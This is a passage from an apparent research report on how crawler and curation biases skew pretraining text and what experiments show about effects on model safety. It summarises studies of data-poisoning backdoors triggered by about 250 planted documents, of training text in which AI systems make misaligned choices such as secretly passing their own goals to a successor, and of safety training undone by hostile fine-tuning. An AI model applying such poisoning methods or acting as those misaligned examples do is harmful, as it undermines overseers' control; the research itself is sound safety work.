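A quota does not correct skew within a topic. In the earlier calculation, refusals by newspapers raised misinformation's share of news from 10% to about 16%. If developers then double the amount of news in the corpus, they double both the reliable reporting and the misinformation, so the share stays at about 16%. It changes only if another filter separates the two.

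Most safety-relevant distinctions lie within broad topics such as science and technology. A quota for that topic doesn't separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology, or a careful study of AI failures from an advertisement for a chatbot. The Olmo benchmarks also test knowledge, mathematics and code, so quotas based on them don't show which mixture is safest.

### Replacing what the crawler missed

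Only text from another source can replace pages that the crawler never fetched. Common Crawl supplies nearly 79% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Its mathematical pages make up 2.6% of the mix and its other pages 76.1%. Academic PDFs supply 13.6%, code 6.9%, scientific papers in their original typesetting format 0.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

The PDFs come from the developers' own crawler, which started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million documents. This helps make up for the scholarly pages Common Crawl misses. But the crawler obeys robots.txt and does not bypass paywalls, so it can't recover articles from newspapers that disallow crawlers. The added scientific papers may also include more hazardous biology.

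Licensed news archives can supply the articles that publishers withhold from crawlers, but not deleted forum threads or blogs without incoming links. Books may add long, careful arguments about ethics, but they take time to publish and so cover little of how the newest AI systems behave. Code adds little to most of the six kinds of safety-relevant text.

Developers can also generate text of whatever kind the crawl lacks. Tice and colleagues used language models to write about 15 million documents, or 11 billion tokens, in which AI systems behave well or badly. Rewriting crawled pages, by contrast, can preserve much of the crawl's skew. When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase web documents, claims that one company was better than a rival survived in 65.3% of them.

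A small supplement has to be very rich in the missing content to offset a shortage in a large crawl. Suppose essays about AI make up 1% of the web but only 0.5% of the Common Crawl text, which supplies three quarters of a corpus. To bring the whole corpus to 1%, these essays would have to make up 2.5% of the other quarter (0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 2.5% = 1%). Academic papers might well reach that figure for technical writing about AI, but they would not replace personal accounts of using a chatbot.

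### What developers disclose, and how far the findings apply

Olmo 3 is unusually open, with published counts, proportions and tools. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, mostly on language models released up to 2024, and found a trend towards secrecy. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of how the developers filtered harmful text from pretraining data. Google's report on Gemma covered the subject in a few general sentences.

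Leading developers of closed models don't seem to have published a breakdown like Olmo 3's in 2025 or 2026, so outsiders don't know how much of their training text comes from Common Crawl, their own crawlers, licences or synthetic documents. Some findings on Common Crawl probably apply to these models better than others do.

The findings on sites that refuse crawlers are the easiest to apply to AI developers' own crawls, at least when those crawlers obey robots.txt, because sites refuse OpenAI's GPTBot about as often as CCBot. Some developers may since have regained some of the missing news through licences.

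The findings on links are harder to apply to a company that runs its own crawler. Any crawler that relies on links will tend to miss pages that no other page links to, but the company need not rank hosts by harmonic centrality or stop after two billion pages. It could also return to busy forums every hour and capture many posts that a monthly crawler misses.

A company's crawler may also collect more of each page. Graf and colleagues note that some crawlers, unlike CCBot, load pages in a full browser and run their scripts. Such a crawler would collect comments that load after the article, so a corpus built from its pages could contain more hostile replies and more reader corrections than one built from Common Crawl.

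## How much a change in the mixture changes the model

Even a large skew in a corpus matters for safety only if it changes how the trained model behaves. Researchers test this by training several models that differ in only part of their training text, then asking them all the same questions. This is expensive. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, although these are far smaller than the leading commercial models. Most studies therefore compare a few very different mixtures, which makes an effect easier to detect but doesn't test the smaller differences that a crawler might cause.

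### Writing about AI

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a later stage with longer documents and higher-quality data. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they removed the documents that their blocklist flagged as AI discourse and repeated remaining documents to fill the gap. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents equal to about 1% of it. These documents described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

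The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so these held-out questions show whether an effect carries over to new situations.

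They also tried adding the documents late, either during midtraining only or in a final stage of 1 billion tokens. All the models then went through the same post-training. First came supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to prefer the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-training figures are for prompts that did not tell the model to be helpful or harmless.

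| Training text | Covered questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before | Covered questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Without AI discourse | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned examples in final stage | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
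| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned examples in final stage | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Before post-training, removing AI discourse lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the covered questions and 18 on the held-out ones. That suggests ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat more likely to make misaligned choices. But the blocklist also removed a lot of unrelated text, which may have contributed to the difference.

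Spreading misaligned examples throughout training added only 6 points on the covered questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. Adding them late raised both figures sharply, even with less than a tenth as much synthetic text. Tice and colleagues do not have a clear explanation for why the timing of the examples mattered more than their number.

Post-training changed how the models ranked. The model trained on misaligned examples throughout made misaligned choices less often than the unfiltered model (27% compared with 35%), while the models trained on them late made such choices more often. Text about badly behaved AI can therefore make the finished model better or worse, depending on when it appears in training.

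The form of the text also mattered. In a separate test, the researchers added about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that much of a story is about plot and scenery, and that the targeted documents may have worked partly because they resembled the test questions. Natural writing about AI, including novels, news and the blogger's essay about the chatbot's dangerous advice, also focuses much less than the targeted documents on how an AI should act in a crisis.

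The unfiltered model's 45% score may partly reflect uncertainty about how to answer, because a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The researchers also trained only one model on each mixture, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. Choosing between two written options also differs greatly from acting over many steps in a real system.

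### Toxic text and harmful requests

Training on more toxic text makes a model more toxic at first but can make the toxicity easier to remove. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, the older filtered corpus, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture. The researchers then scored the models' replies to prompts from the ToxiGen benchmark for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100.

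Before post-training, the score rose from 41.4 without 4chan to 49.5 with 10% 4chan. After post-training, it fell as the share of 4chan increased, up to a point:

| Share of 4chan | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

The 4chan posts made DPO much more effective but made little difference to supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues propose that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to other abilities. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers trained to recognise toxic text from a model's internal activity were slightly more accurate on the model trained on 25% 4chan data than on the one trained on none.

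Steering, a technique that adjusts the model's internal activity as it generates text, produced a similar pattern. Under strong steering, an automated attack obtained harmful answers to 38.5% of requests from the model trained on 10% 4chan data and 46% from the model trained without it. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models, so the 4chan data did not protect the model by itself.

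The experiment doesn't show what happens when a model has seen no toxic text. Mendu and colleagues found that about 2% of C4 pages were toxic, so even the model trained without 4chan posts had some toxic examples to learn from. The models given more 4chan posts also trained on more text in total, because the researchers added the posts without removing other text.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also found that removing harmful text from training data can make a model less safe. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems to see whether the refusals lasted. After this fine-tuning, a model trained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one trained only on the documents that the researchers' classifiers rated safest complied with 43.8%.

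Adding text worked better than removing it. Rewriting moderately harmful documents to explain their context reduced compliance to 33.6%. Conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request brought it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why certain actions are wrong brought it to 20.0%. The full method, which also tagged harmful passages so that the software could steer the model away from similar text, reduced compliance to 8.4%.

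These gains did not extend to every kind of attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested several of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. Prompts containing a series of examples could also get harmful answers from the filtered models.

The two studies of filtering measured different behaviour at different stages, which may explain why filtering reduced misaligned choices in the study of AI discourse but increased compliance with harmful requests in the study by Maini and colleagues. Maini and colleagues tested models after post-training and further fine-tuning. In the study of AI discourse, the advantage of filtering had already shrunk from 14 points to 4 by the end of post-training. Neither result supports the view that removing more bad text from a corpus makes a model proportionally safer.

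### Hazardous knowledge

Removing text works better when the aim is to keep a model from learning specific facts. The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues applied to their 6.9-billion-parameter models reduced accuracy to chance on one version of a hazardous biology test, in which the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no apparent loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

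They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted this after 10,000 training steps. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, was much less durable, and even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering affects knowledge and behaviour differently. A precise fact appears in few documents, and a model that never saw them has little else to learn it from. A model doesn't need such precise information to be rude or to help with a harmful request. This hypothesis would explain why removing hazardous biology worked when removing toxic text did not.

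A crawler's biases would rarely remove a subject as thoroughly as this filter did. If 40 pages describe a laboratory method and a crawl misses half of them, a model may still learn the method from the other 20. If only one page describes it and the crawl misses that page, the model might not learn the method. The study did not test how much a model learns when half of the relevant documents remain.

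Missing knowledge also gives less protection when a model can look things up. The filtered models did well on hazardous biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A model with a search tool might therefore find and use a page that the crawler missed.

### When the number of documents matters more than their share

Distortion ratios compare shares, but planted text can affect a model even when its share is tiny. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, hidden responses that a model gives only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

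The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mostly giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 planted documents, although their share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035% in the smallest models to 0.00016% in the largest. It did not work with 100 documents. The researchers got similar results with a trigger that switched the model's language, and with planted examples in fine-tuning data.

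A likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so adding more of it does little to counteract what the model learns from the planted documents. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model must be trained on the planted text in a certain number of successive updates to learn the backdoor. Ordinary text still has some effect, since continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

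*No Safe Dose*, a study of image generators, expresses the distinction between count and share as an equation:

U = N × p,

where N is the size of the training set, p is the share of unsafe items and U is their number. If a model responds to p, doubling the training set at a constant share changes nothing. If it responds to U, the larger set is more dangerous (*No Safe Dose* (2026) proposes varying N and p separately to tell these apart).

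Graf and colleagues provide evidence that count also matters for planted opinions. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. They report the planted text as a share of training tokens, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can also calculate the amount. The last two columns show the increase in preference over a model trained without planted text, in percentage points.

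| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Increase before instruction training | Increase after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Before instruction training, similar amounts of planted text had similar effects on the two models, although the text made up ten times as large a share of the smaller model's training data. Instruction training then weakened the effect more in the larger model. At the highest planted share, the smallest model retained about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15%.

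If these results apply to larger corpora, a crawl that halves the share of planted text may give little protection, because hundreds of documents could still get through. Adding ordinary pages would lower the share further without reducing the number of planted documents. A backdoor also requires documents that all teach the same response to the same trigger, so the 564 decoy pages found in Common Crawl would not create one through their number alone.

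The finding may not extend to broad behaviour such as toxicity. Nearly every conversation in a corpus gives the model some evidence about how people talk, so polite text directly counteracts abusive text. The share of each probably matters more for toxicity than for a rare trigger, but these experiments did not test that.

### Does post-training make the differences unimportant?

The AI assistants that most people use have been through post-training, so differences that disappear at that stage may matter little for them in practice. Immediately after safety training, the models that Maini and colleagues trained all rarely complied with harmful requests, whatever their pretraining text. Planted opinions mostly faded in the larger models. In the study of AI discourse, the gap between the models that saw misaligned examples throughout and those that saw aligned examples throughout fell from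 42 points to 14.

Another result in that study suggests that post-training matters. Tice and colleagues gave their questions to the released 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. It chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, close to the 13% for their own model trained with aligned examples throughout. The researchers had not added such examples to Olmo 3's training data, but its post-training included reinforcement learning, which theirs did not. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways, including their pretraining data, but it suggests that developers can reach a similar score without adding aligned examples.

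The case against relying on post-training is that its effects can be shallow. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that as few as ten hostile examples can undo a model's safety training, and that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. It also cites a theory by Ji and colleagues that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. In the mathematics test, models that had looked equally safe differed greatly in safety after harmless fine-tuning, which is consistent with post-training having shallow effects.

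In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), the text at the end of pretraining affected how well refusals survived DPO. The refusal rate on a set of unsafe prompts fell by 51.2 percentage points in models whose last 500 million tokens were ordinary web text, and by 35.7 points in models that received safety text instead. The researchers repeated 219 million tokens of safety text to fill the space, but showing it only once worked just as well (a drop of 35.3 points). These figures are averages over three training runs.

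Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their finished models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models mostly kept the rates of misaligned choices they had at the end of post-training. This counts against the theory that models drift back to their pretraining behaviour, but it shows that the remaining differences between the models can last.

These findings are compatible if post-training mainly changes the behaviour that its examples cover. Tice and colleagues used safety examples mostly about toxicity and dangerous requests, but tested the models on deception and seeking power. They suggest that this mismatch explains why some models got worse during post-training. A skew in pretraining text is therefore more likely to matter for behaviour that developers forget to train or test.

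It is unclear whether these effects grow or shrink as models get larger. Planted opinions faded more in larger models, but Tice and colleagues cite evidence from Ji and colleagues that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data. The largest model trained from scratch in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test on a leading commercial model.

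Post-training also can't make up for every gap in the corpus. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a theory by Marks and colleagues that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training then brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. On this theory, a corpus with few examples of careful, honest behaviour gives post-training less to build on. But the experiments with synthetic text show that developers can make up for a shortage in the crawl by adding such examples themselves.

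### How these changes compare with a crawler's biases

Most of these experiments changed the training text far more, or in a more targeted way, than a crawler is likely to. The table lists them alongside the distortion ratios estimated in earlier sections.

| Kind of text | Change in the experiments | Estimated effect of crawling or curation |
|---|---|---|
| AI discourse | Removal of nearly all of it, or addition of about 1% targeted text | No measurement |
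| Toxic text | Addition of 4chan posts, from 5% to 25% of the mixture | Hateful tweets: 0.97 from deletion; hateful pages: about 1.5 from curation |
| Hazardous biology | Removal of all documents with at least two blocklisted terms | No measurement |
| Misinformation as a share of news | None | About 1.6 from sites that refuse crawlers |

Pages that promote hate or violence make up about 0.2% of Common Crawl, so doubling them would add about 0.2 percentage points. The smallest step in the 4chan experiment added 5 points, or 25 times as much, although not every 4chan post is hateful. A distortion ratio of 0.97 would change the share of hateful pages by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Such a small change is unlikely to have a noticeable effect on a finished model.

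The amounts are closer for AI discourse. Under the earlier assumptions about the blocklist's errors, it makes up between 0.9% and 4.7% of the filtered corpus. Adding another 1% of the corpus in such writing would slightly more than double the low estimate and increase the high estimate by about a fifth. A crawler's biases might plausibly produce a change of that size.

But the added text was much more targeted than ordinary writing about AI. Tice and colleagues generated an average of nearly 2,800 misaligned documents for each covered question, and these explained why the AI chose one action and rejected the other. A crawl that over-represented writing about AI would mostly add more news, product pages, technical articles and fiction. Even the targeted misaligned documents had no effect on the held-out questions when the researchers spread them throughout training. A twofold change in the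 amount of natural writing about AI may therefore have only a small effect, but nobody has trained models to test this.

Researchers cannot reliably estimate the effect of a change in the mixture by drawing a straight line between the mixtures they have tested. Removing nearly all AI discourse lowered misaligned choices by 14 points before post-training, but removing half of it would not necessarily lower them by 7. In the 4chan experiment, toxicity after DPO fell and then rose as the share of 4chan data increased. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, raising the planted share from 0.001% to 0.01% increased the effect from 11.2 to 18.7 points, but raising it to 0.1% increased the effect only to 19.0.

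None of these studies changed the ratio of reliable news reporting to misinformation while keeping the rest of the corpus the same. The planted opinions show that repeated one-sided claims can shift what a model prefers, but news reports on the same event often contradict each other. A model might learn the correct version from the remaining reliable reports, or it might learn that people disagree. We can't tell from these experiments how much misinformation a model would repeat if misinformation rose from 10% to 16% of the news in its training data.

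*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) explains why nobody has measured a full curve. Statistically reliable results would require training many language models from scratch on different mixtures, which would take more computing power than the researchers could justify. They instead trained small models on an artificial task and varied the share of misaligned data. Such models can show how the composition of pretraining data affects later misalignment, but they can't show how large the effect would be for English web text, or whether a twofold change there would matter.

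## How the distortion could be measured and corrected

Measuring how far a crawl departs from the web takes far fewer resources than training models on many different data mixtures. Survey statisticians usually correct uneven samples by giving more weight to the items that were less likely to be included, which works as long as someone can estimate that likelihood.

### Weighting by inverse inclusion probability

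Each crawled page gets a weight of 1/π, where π is its probability of entering the crawl. A page with a one-in-ten chance therefore represents ten such pages, most of which the crawler missed.

Suppose 1,000 posts appear on a forum in a month. Moderators delete 200 of them after three days, and the other 800 stay up permanently. A crawler visits every 30 days and fetches every post that is online, so a post that gets deleted has a 3/30 chance of being captured.

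| Posts | Published | Hostile | Inclusion probability | Expected in crawl | Hostile in crawl | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 800 | 40 | 1 | 800 | 40 | 1 |
| Deleted after three days | 200 | 60 | 0.1 | 20 | 6 | 10 |

Hostile posts make up 10% of what people published but only 46/820, or 5.6%, of the crawl. Weighting restores the true share:

(40 × 1 + 6 × 10) / (800 × 1 + 20 × 10) = 100/1,000 = 10%.

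The correction depends heavily on those 20 short-lived posts. If three of them were hostile instead of six, the estimate would be 7%, and if nine were, it would be 13%. Errors at least that large would occur in about one crawl in five. A common rule of thumb for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 357 here, so the 820 posts provide about as much information as 357 equally weighted ones would.

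Weights also cause a problem in training, because a developer would have to show the model each short-lived post ten times. The corpus would then have the right share of hostile text, but all the hostile text from deleted posts would come from the same six posts, which the model might memorise. If the developer allowed at most seven repeats, the limit Olmo 3's developers used for their best pages, the hostile share would be 82/940, or 8.7%. Capping the weights this way makes an estimate steadier but leaves some of the bias.

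Weighting cannot correct for pages that had no chance of inclusion. If the forum also has a members' area whose posts have an inclusion probability of zero, their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The calculation above would still give 10%, with no sign that anything was missing.

### Estimating how fast pages disappear

Nobody knows in advance how long a post will last, so Foerderer recommends a pilot test in which researchers collect addresses as soon as the pages appear, then request them again at regular intervals to see when they disappear. He also describes a method from Marconi (2022) in which researchers first fit a survival model to estimate the rate at which each kind of page disappears (its hazard rate), then give more weight to surviving pages of the kinds that disappear faster.

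If the hazard rate h is constant and a crawler visits every T days, the weight that corrects for disappearance is

w = hT / (1 − e^(−hT)).

Suppose a pilot study follows 200 forum comments and 200 blog articles for 30 days. The comments spend a combined 1,900 days online and 190 of them disappear, so their hazard rate is 190/1,900, or 0.1 per day. Only six articles disappear in about 5,900 combined days, a rate of 0.001 per day. With monthly crawls, each captured comment gets a weight of 3.2 and each captured article a weight of 1.02.

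This weighting gives wrong results if the comments that disappear differ from the ones that survive. When moderators remove mainly insults, tripling the weight of the surviving comments mostly adds polite ones. The researchers would need separate hazard rates for hostile and polite comments, which they can estimate if they save and classify each comment at the start of the pilot. A constant rate also fits poorly where moderators make most of their deletions early, as they did on Reddit.

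When pages are missing for reasons other than disappearance, *Selective scraping, sampling and other methods to minimize known causes of biases* (Kowarik and Daas, 2025) suggests treating web data as a non-probability sample, in which the chances of inclusion are unknown but other information explains them well enough. A researcher could predict whether a page is in Common Crawl from its site's language, size, centrality and robots.txt rules, then use the predicted probability to weight the pages. Fitting this model requires examples of pages the crawler missed, so the researcher needs a sample from outside the crawl.

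### A test that could be run now

Researchers could measure the distortion ratio for each kind of safety-relevant text directly with existing tools. They would start from lists of registered domains. Lawenda has already drawn a random sample from the Slovak registry's public list. The other four registries in that study don't publish theirs, but researchers can request the lists for .com and many other generic endings through ICANN, which coordinates domain names. They would then pick domains at random, list each site's pages from its links, sitemaps and news feeds, and draw pages from those lists. They would sample large sites more heavily and weight the results to correct for this, as Visokay and colleagues did within Common Crawl.

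The researchers would then fetch each page repeatedly over two months, starting as soon as possible after publication. One program would imitate CCBot by identifying itself as a crawler, running from Virginia and ignoring scripts. Two identical browsers would run side by side in another country to show how much pages vary by chance, and a third browser would run somewhere else. For sites that refuse crawlers, the researchers would need the owner's permission or volunteers with a browser extension like the one in the German news study.

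Next, a classifier would sort the pages into the six kinds of safety-relevant content, and people would check a subset. Rearranging the earlier formula for detector errors then gives the corrected share:

t = (m − f) / (r − f).

Here m is the share of pages flagged, r is the classifier's recall and f is its false-positive rate. In the earlier example, the correction turns the measured 2.78% back into the true 1%. The researchers should estimate r and f separately for pages inside and outside the crawl. Visokay and colleagues also let their detectors' error rates vary with language and other features of a page, and included the uncertainty about those rates in their final intervals.

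The researchers would look up the addresses in Common Crawl's URL index to find out which pages the crawler captured. They should also search for the text, since the same article may be stored under another address. Common Crawl warns that even counting the pages it has crawled from one site is more complicated than it sounds. The researchers couldn't match new pages against an existing open corpus such as Olmo 3's, because its crawls stop at the end of 2024. But Olmo 3's developers published their tools, so the researchers could run the captured pages through the same filters and see which pass.

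#### How large the sample must be

Suppose the crawl contains 10% of all sampled pages but only 14 of the 200 that promote hate, or 7%. The distortion ratio is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.42 to 1.16, so the crawl might not under-represent hate. If the sample included 2,000 pages that promote hate and the crawl contained 140 of them, the ratio would be the same but the interval would narrow to between 0.60 and 0.82.

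Pages that promote hate or violence make up about 0.2% of Common Crawl. If they are about as common on the web, finding 2,000 of them would take a sample of about a million pages. To distinguish a ratio of 0.97, the estimate for deleted hateful tweets, from 1, the sample would need about 40,000 such pages, or around 20 million pages in total. Both sample sizes are minimums, because a crawler tends to include or miss a site's pages together.

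The table gives rough costs for a million pages, with ten visits from each of the four programs. The prices are assumptions.

| Part | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the sample | Obtain domain lists and find the pages on each site | Two months of a programmer's time |
| Fetching | 40 million requests, about 7 terabytes of HTML | $3,000 for servers and storage |
| Machine classification | 1 billion tokens at $1 per million | $1,000 |
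| Human checks | 6,000 pages, two readers, two minutes each | $16,000 at $40 an hour |
| Volunteers | 400 people at $50 each | $20,000 |
| Matching and filtering | Index and filtering tools are free | One or two months of a programmer's time |

The 40 million requests are less than 2% of the number of pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 archive. Apart from salaries, the test would cost about $40,000, a little more than Tice and colleagues estimate for training one of their models.

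#### What the test would miss

The test would not cover discussion behind logins. Volunteers could record what they see in a private group, but the other members would not have agreed to that. The test would also miss posts that vanish before the first fetch and pages that no link, sitemap or feed leads to. Its results would describe current crawls, but most of the text in today's corpora comes from older crawls, made when fewer newspapers refused crawlers. A ratio for the corpus would also not measure how much the distortion changes a model's behaviour.

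### Representative or composed

A developer who knows the distortion ratios still has to decide what to do about them. The developer could try to match the web's proportions, or ignore them and decide how much of each kind of text to include.

The main argument for a representative corpus is that developers can only set quotas for kinds of text they have thought of. In 2020, few would have set one for customers' accounts of being misled by chatbots, but a corpus that matched the web would have included these accounts as people began to write them. Matching the web also spares developers from deciding which moral views deserve more space. However, they would still have to choose between matching what people publish and matching what people read, and the published web includes a lot of spam.

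The web's proportions came about for reasons unrelated to safety, which is an argument for choosing the mix of training data deliberately instead of copying them. In the 4chan experiment, toxicity after post-training was lowest when about 15% of the mixture came from 4chan, far more than any representative crawl would contain. Adding examples of well-behaved AI also changed models more than correcting a crawl probably would. However, nobody knows which mixture is safest, and one that improves one behaviour may worsen another.

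Leading developers already choose the makeup of their training corpora to some extent. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports generating synthetic data for subjects, languages and tasks where specialised training data is comparatively scarce. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, describes a deliberately diverse range of languages that includes Basque and Breton.

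Deliberately choosing the mix of training text is easiest to justify for kinds of text whose effects researchers have tested, such as hazardous biology and writing about AI. For the rest, staying near the web's proportions is a reasonable default, because a developer who departs from them is guessing. Either way, a developer could compare the corpus with a small representative sample to see what the corpus lacks, even if no model ever trains on that sample.

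### Crawling for what is missing

Once developers know what a crawl lacks, they can collect it. Kowarik and Daas describe selective scraping, which starts from existing knowledge of a subject instead of gathering pages in bulk. To study job vacancies, for example, a statistical office can find the websites of companies in a business register, draw a random sample of the sites and scrape only those. It then weights the results to account for companies whose sites it could not find.

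A developer who wanted more writing about AI failures could work the same way from lists of research groups, journals and specialist forums. The choice of sites would then depend on who compiled the lists rather than on how many other sites link to each one. The blogger who wrote about the chatbot's dangerous advice is unlikely to be on any of these lists. Ostendorff also proposes a targeted crawl, which would cover the best-scoring hosts in full, but its aim is to collect useful training text rather than writing about safety.

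To capture short-lived text, Foerderer suggests a program that watches a site and starts scraping when something changes. This would catch some posts that people regretted and withdrew, or that exposed someone's home address. A developer may have good reason to measure how common such posts are without training on them.

#### Seed links from speakers of a language

Common Crawl's Web Languages initiative is for languages that its crawler covers poorly. Volunteers contribute links to sites in their languages, and Common Crawl adds them to its seed crawl, the set of addresses from which the crawler starts. In 2025, Common Crawl asked native speakers to review the contributions for some languages to make sure the links were good.

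Seed links let the crawler find a site without a link from a page it already knows. They may do less to raise the site's priority if the crawler still ranks it by its links from other sites. Volunteers will probably also suggest newspapers, schools and cultural sites more often than forums where people quarrel. That would add reliable information in a small language but few examples of its slurs and coded insults. There seem to be no published figures on how much the project has changed any language's share of the crawl.

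### What the EU's summaries let outsiders check

Outsiders can measure distortion in open corpora, but for closed models they depend on what developers disclose. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

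A provider must name its crawlers, describe how they behave and give the period of collection. It must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, though smaller companies can list fewer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether providers should rank domains separately for each type of content, such as text or images, or all together.

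With such a list, anyone could compare how many reputable newspapers and misinformation sites a provider's crawler had supplied. But the list would leave out most small sites, including the blog with the chatbot essay, and it covers only the provider's own crawling. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider must name it and link to it but doesn't have to list its domains. Nobody could calculate a distortion ratio from these disclosures, because the European Commission doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources and gives only three size bands for text, the largest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens.

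Providers have disclosed even less than the template asks for. In January, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Of the five documents it could assess, the one for the Swiss open model Apertus scored best. By August, most of the large providers had published something, but none had listed the specific websites it crawled, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most named Common Crawl without saying which crawls they had used. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one.

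The summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 fit this pattern. Both companies name Common Crawl but no particular crawl, and describe the domains they scraped only by category, such as government resources or mathematics sites. OpenAI also says it takes steps to apply sites' robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public web datasets as well as to its own crawling. If it applies current rules to old crawls, those crawls would supply fewer pages from newspapers that have since blocked GPTBot, and the shortage of reliable news could be larger than in a corpus that keeps the old pages.

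Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Fuller lists of domains would still not show how a developer's crawler chose its pages. Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that outsiders don't know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discover pages or decide which to collect, and argues that knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why it is there.

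One easy improvement would be for developers to name the Common Crawl archives they used. Researchers could then check the index for those months to see whether any given site's pages were available to the developer, though not whether they survived filtering.
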